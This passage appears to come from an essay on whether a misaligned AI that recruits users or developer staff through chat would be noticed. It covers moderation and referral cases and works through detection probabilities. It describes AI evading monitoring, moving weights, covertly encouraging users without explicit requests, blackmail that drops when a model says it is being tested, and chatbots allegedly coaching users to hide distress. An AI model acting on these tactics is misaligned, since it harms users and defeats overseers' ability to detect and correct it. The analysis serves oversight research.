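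Unlike most of the risks in this argument, the risk of an AI recruiting its developer's staff concerns a limited number of people known to their employer. The developer could give staff a separate assistant for personal matters, not connected to its internal systems. It could also require a second person to approve any act that moves a model's weights or weakens its monitoring. The AI would then need two helpers at the same time. If it had a one in 250 chance of persuading each and they decided independently, it would have a one in 62,500 chance of persuading both.

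## The records that conversations leave and who would notice

An AI that tried to recruit a user through chat would leave a written record of the whole approach on the servers of the company that can switch it off, whereas a human recruiter can meet a target in person and leave nothing in writing. This record is the best reason to doubt the argument's sixth premise, that the AI's influence goes unnoticed long enough to matter, but it protects people only if somebody reads it in time.

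How long people have to notice depends on the AI's aim. If it needs one password, it may not matter that somebody finds the conversation a week later. Marek, the invented night worker, spared a machine that was useful to the AI only while it kept running, so anyone who read his conversations months later could still have it erased.

### Who reads the record

A conversation normally exists in two copies, one in the company's systems and one in the user's own chat history. Several kinds of reader can get at them:

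| Reader | What they can see | What makes them look |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | Nearly everything users type | Nothing, since they run all the time |
| Company reviewers | A flagged conversation and the user's past behaviour | A flag |
| Police | What the company sends them | A referral, or a crime under investigation |
| Courts | The logs that the two sides produce | A prosecution or a lawsuit |
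| Friends and relatives | The history on the person's device | Usually a death or an arrest |

A large share of the conversations pass through software without any person reading them. At OpenAI, reviewers decide whether a flagged conversation is harmless, needs a closer look, or either breaks the rules or points to violence. The company fully investigates only a small number of cases.

Police see even less. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations in the first half of 2026, along with 620 requests for other account data and 28 emergency requests. In the previous six months, OpenAI received 75 requests for content and handed over data in response to 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. Requests are rising fast, but ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so police are very unlikely to read any particular conversation unless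 a crime has already led them to the user.

Relatives tend to be the last to find out. Sophie Rottenberg's parents learned what she had told ChatGPT only after her death, when her friend found the conversation. The user is therefore best placed to raise an early alarm, because they have read every word and can show it to anyone.

Anyone reviewing the records must also read the assistant's replies. OpenAI's published rules are mainly about users who might be dangerous, but in Marek's case the danger lies in what the assistant wrote. Someone who read only his messages would find an angry employee who was tempted to disobey his manager. A similar gap may have occurred in a Brazilian case. OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer who had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil, where police arrested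 him. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's answers. If the lawyer is right, the investigators could not have judged what the chatbot contributed.

### Conversations that nobody acted on

Jonathan Gavalas, the Florida man who went on armed missions for a Gemini persona, left the best-known example of a conversation record that allegedly went unread. His family's complaint says that Google's moderation system put 38 "sensitive query" flags on his account between August and October 2025. These flags mark signs of violence, self-harm or illegal activity. According to BroBible's *Father Of Florida Man Sues Google, Blames Gemini AI Chatbot*, the family alleges that no person ever reviewed the conversations and that nobody restricted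 the account.

BroBible also reports that Google disputes this, but the company statement it quotes is about what Gemini wrote, including the referrals to a crisis hotline, and does not mention the flags. Both accounts may be true, because a flag need not lead to human review, and Google may use flags for something else, such as deciding when to show a hotline number.

Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in July 2025. Her mother sued OpenAI in San Francisco the following year, alleging that Carrier had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times in the months before her death, and that OpenAI's systems neither flagged these conversations for human review nor stopped them. According to the complaint, ChatGPT at first directed Carrier to hotlines and emergency services, but it became more personal after updates meant to make it sound natural,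 and it sometimes criticised both her partner and the hotlines.

OpenAI did not immediately respond when Futurism asked for comment. Hindustan Times' *'Maybe this is the end'* reports the company's general statement that it trains its systems to guide people with thoughts of self-harm towards professional help. This does not address the claim that nobody reviewed Carrier's conversations, which her mother found after her death.

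If the allegations are true, a chatbot can exchange alarming messages with a user for weeks or months without any employee reading them. The allegations are weak evidence of how often this happens, because families sue when things have gone badly. Someone whom a reviewer helped in time has no reason to sue, and the public would probably never hear of it.

### Tumbler Ridge

People at an AI company had read the record of Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and a sibling at home, then five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

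OpenAI's software flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025 over descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. The company banned the account but did not call the police. It later said, in a statement quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), that the activity had not shown "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI said it avoids reporting too readily because a surprise police visit can be distressing and reporting can compromise users' privacy.

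The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that teachers, students and a principal claim in court that an internal safety team wanted to refer the chat logs to police and that company leaders vetoed it. They attribute the veto to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, and "completely untrue" that the people who make such decisions do not prioritise safety. Neither denial contradicts the claim that the safety team recommended a referral. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised to the town for the company not reporting the account.

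In September British Columbia filed its own suit over the shooting. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* says it followed 37 others in American courts. The province alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the attacker's violent ideas, and wants OpenAI to produce the logs. OpenAI gave them to the police after the shooting, but the public has not seen them.

Van Rootselaar evaded the ban with a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had announced her name. The company admitted this in a letter described in Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. OpenAI promised Canada's government that it would get better at detecting banned users who return and give Canadian police a direct contact.

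Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police already knew about Van Rootselaar's mental health problems and had removed guns from her home, then later returned them. A call from OpenAI might have changed their assessment, or they might just have added it to her file. There are also objections to making such calls routine. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*, the technology and human rights lawyer Cynthia Khoo warns against turning AI companies into a private surveillance wing of the police.

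The case bears on the sixth premise because it shows that noticing a danger and stopping it are separate steps. Here they were eight months apart, with a disputed decision in between. But a company that suspected its own model would face a simpler choice. It could examine the model or take it out of service without having to show that a user was about to hurt somebody or send police to anyone's home. However, it would lose revenue, and it would first have to suspect the model.

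### What companies report, and to whom

OpenAI has since disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about one for every six million of its 1.2 billion weekly users. The company says the referrals are disrupting violent plots. Rijo points out that it did not give figures for earlier quarters, or say which countries received the referrals or how many led to arrests, so outsiders cannot tell whether 200 is a lot.

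At the same time, OpenAI also announced a feature that will automatically end chats in which someone appears fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. The first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026, and OpenAI plans to publish another every six months. It has not committed to including the number of referrals by country or the error rates of its checks.

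The Trusted Contact feature lets OpenAI alert a person the user has chosen when suicide or self-harm comes up. Trained staff review each case first, which OpenAI says it tries to do in under an hour. The alert explains that self-harm came up and asks the contact to check in, but it includes none of the conversation, so the contact would not learn what the chatbot had written. A check-in might still help, since a conversation with a friend is one of the things most likely to interrupt an approach. Marek would not get one through this feature because he has not mentioned suicide, and Carrier died before the feature existed.

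The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that similar alerts for parents of teenagers did not arrive in Common Sense Media's tests, even when testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts on new accounts. OpenAI has disputed the tests.

California's SB 243, which took effect in 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing the chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The procedure must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027, the companies must also report the number of these referrals to the state each year. The law does not require them to inform the police or a relative, and it does not cover cases where a chatbot encourages a user to harm an employer.

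In November 2026 the parents of a 13-year-old girl sued Google partly under the law, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'*. They allege that Gemini helped her plan her suicide, which she did not attempt, coached her to hide her distress from her family, and never alerted them or her school. Google replied that it has long shown hotline information in its search engine and has built the same protections into its AI search features. If the allegation about hiding her distress is true, a chatbot can make relatives less likely to notice a user's distress even when it has no aim of its own.

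Outside this area, companies have much more freedom. According to Tom's Hardware, the privacy policy OpenAI applied in Canada allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public, but did not require it to. A firmer duty can lead to many more reports. American law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, though it notes that several may concern the same user or file. The comparison with 200 referrals for violence is rough, because software can often recognise a known image exactly, but no list of known files would help it recognise harmful encouragement.

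### The arithmetic of being noticed

Let r be the chance that somebody reports an approach. If the approaches are independent, the chance that N of them all stay unreported is:

(1 − r)^N

If r, the chance that an approach is reported, is 1 per cent, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of 100 approaches is reported, but only a 0.7 per cent chance with 500. If one person in 100 agrees to help, those 500 approaches produce an average of five helpers and five reports.

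A more informative measure is how many helpers the AI would gain before the first report. Suppose each approach gains a helper with probability h, leads to a report with probability r, and otherwise has neither result. Approaches with neither result don't affect whether a helper or a report comes first, so the chance that a helper comes first is h ÷ (h + r). The chance of gaining five helpers before any report is that number to the fifth power. The table includes the two success rates for human recruiters from earlier sections, one in 250 and one in 5,000.

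| Chance of gaining a helper (h) | Chance of a report (r) | At least one helper before the first report | At least five helpers before the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 50% | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 62% |
| 1 in 250 | 1 in 100 | 29% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 | 2% | Almost zero |

Because this formula does not include the number of users, an AI with a billion users gains no more helpers before the first report than an AI with a million, as long as both have enough people to approach. A larger audience helps only if the AI can keep approaching people after the reports begin.

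A misaligned AI might be able to gain helpers for a while before the company stopped it. The formula treats the approaches as if they happened one after another, but copies of a model talk to many people at once. If 500 approaches took place in the same week and the company needed a month to investigate the first report, all five helpers could have acted by then. The company might also dismiss the report. If it acted on only one report in ten, r would in effect fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, which is the difference between the first two rows of the table. So it matters whether anybody reviewed the flags on Gavalas's account.

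The approaches are probably not independent, because copies of one model will tend to make similar approaches and users may react to them in similar ways. Dropping the assumption of independence has two opposite effects. Before the first report, it makes secrecy more likely. Suppose there is an even chance that 2 per cent of users would report this kind of approach and an even chance that nobody would. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance that 500 approaches all stay unreported rises from 0.7 per cent to slightly over 50 per cent.

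If a misaligned AI approached many users in similar ways, one report could expose hundreds of approaches that nobody had found suspicious. A company that takes the report seriously can search its logs for similar conversations, and press coverage can lead users to reread conversations they had thought nothing of.

The 1 per cent estimate also assumes that the user receives a recognisable request. Marek had nothing to report because his assistant never made one. It sympathised with him for weeks and then agreed with an idea he had raised himself. If r is one in 10,000 for approaches like this, there is a 95 per cent chance that none of 500 would be reported.

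But an AI that never asks for anything has to wait for the user to think of something useful to it, and most angry employees never will. The chance of gaining a helper therefore falls along with r, and the table shows that the ratio between the two determines the result. A slow approach also gives other people more opportunities to notice. If each evening carries a one in 1,000 chance that a friend sees the screen or hears about the conversation and becomes worried, the chance over 40 evenings is almost 4 per cent.

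Someone may also discover the approach through its results. When Marek's employer checks its inventory and finds the machines running, it will ask him why. As an unwitting helper, he has no reason to protect the AI and may well answer that the assistant told him it was a good idea. Investigators could then read weeks of conversation that no user or reviewer had thought worth reporting.

### One model, many copies

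Copies of an AI model share the same weights, so proof that one copy had tried to recruit a user would be evidence against all of them. The developer could then withdraw the model from everyone at once, as OpenAI did within days when its April 2025 update of GPT-4o proved too flattering. Arresting one human spy, by contrast, does not stop others. Jim Nicholson volunteered as a spy only months after the arrest of Aldrich Ames.

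Investigators could also test the model in a way they cannot test a spy, by giving it Marek's earlier messages hundreds of times and changing one detail in some of the runs, such as whether the machines in his building hold its files. If the model encouraged him only when the machines held its files, that would be strong evidence that it had an aim in doing so. The result would be less reliable if the model recognised the test, because in Anthropic's experiments Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail far less often when it wrote that it was being tested.

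All of this requires a proven case, and proof has been hard to get. Carrier's lawyers count 18 similar suits against OpenAI in a single California proceeding, all over users who died by suicide or attempted it. The allegations in her case and in Gavalas's concern careless or profit-driven design, which a company can answer by changing its safeguards and releasing a new version. With so many apparent accidents on record, the first deliberate case would probably look like another accident unless investigators could compare many users' logs. Only the company has all of those logs, and families and their lawyers usually have only one person's.
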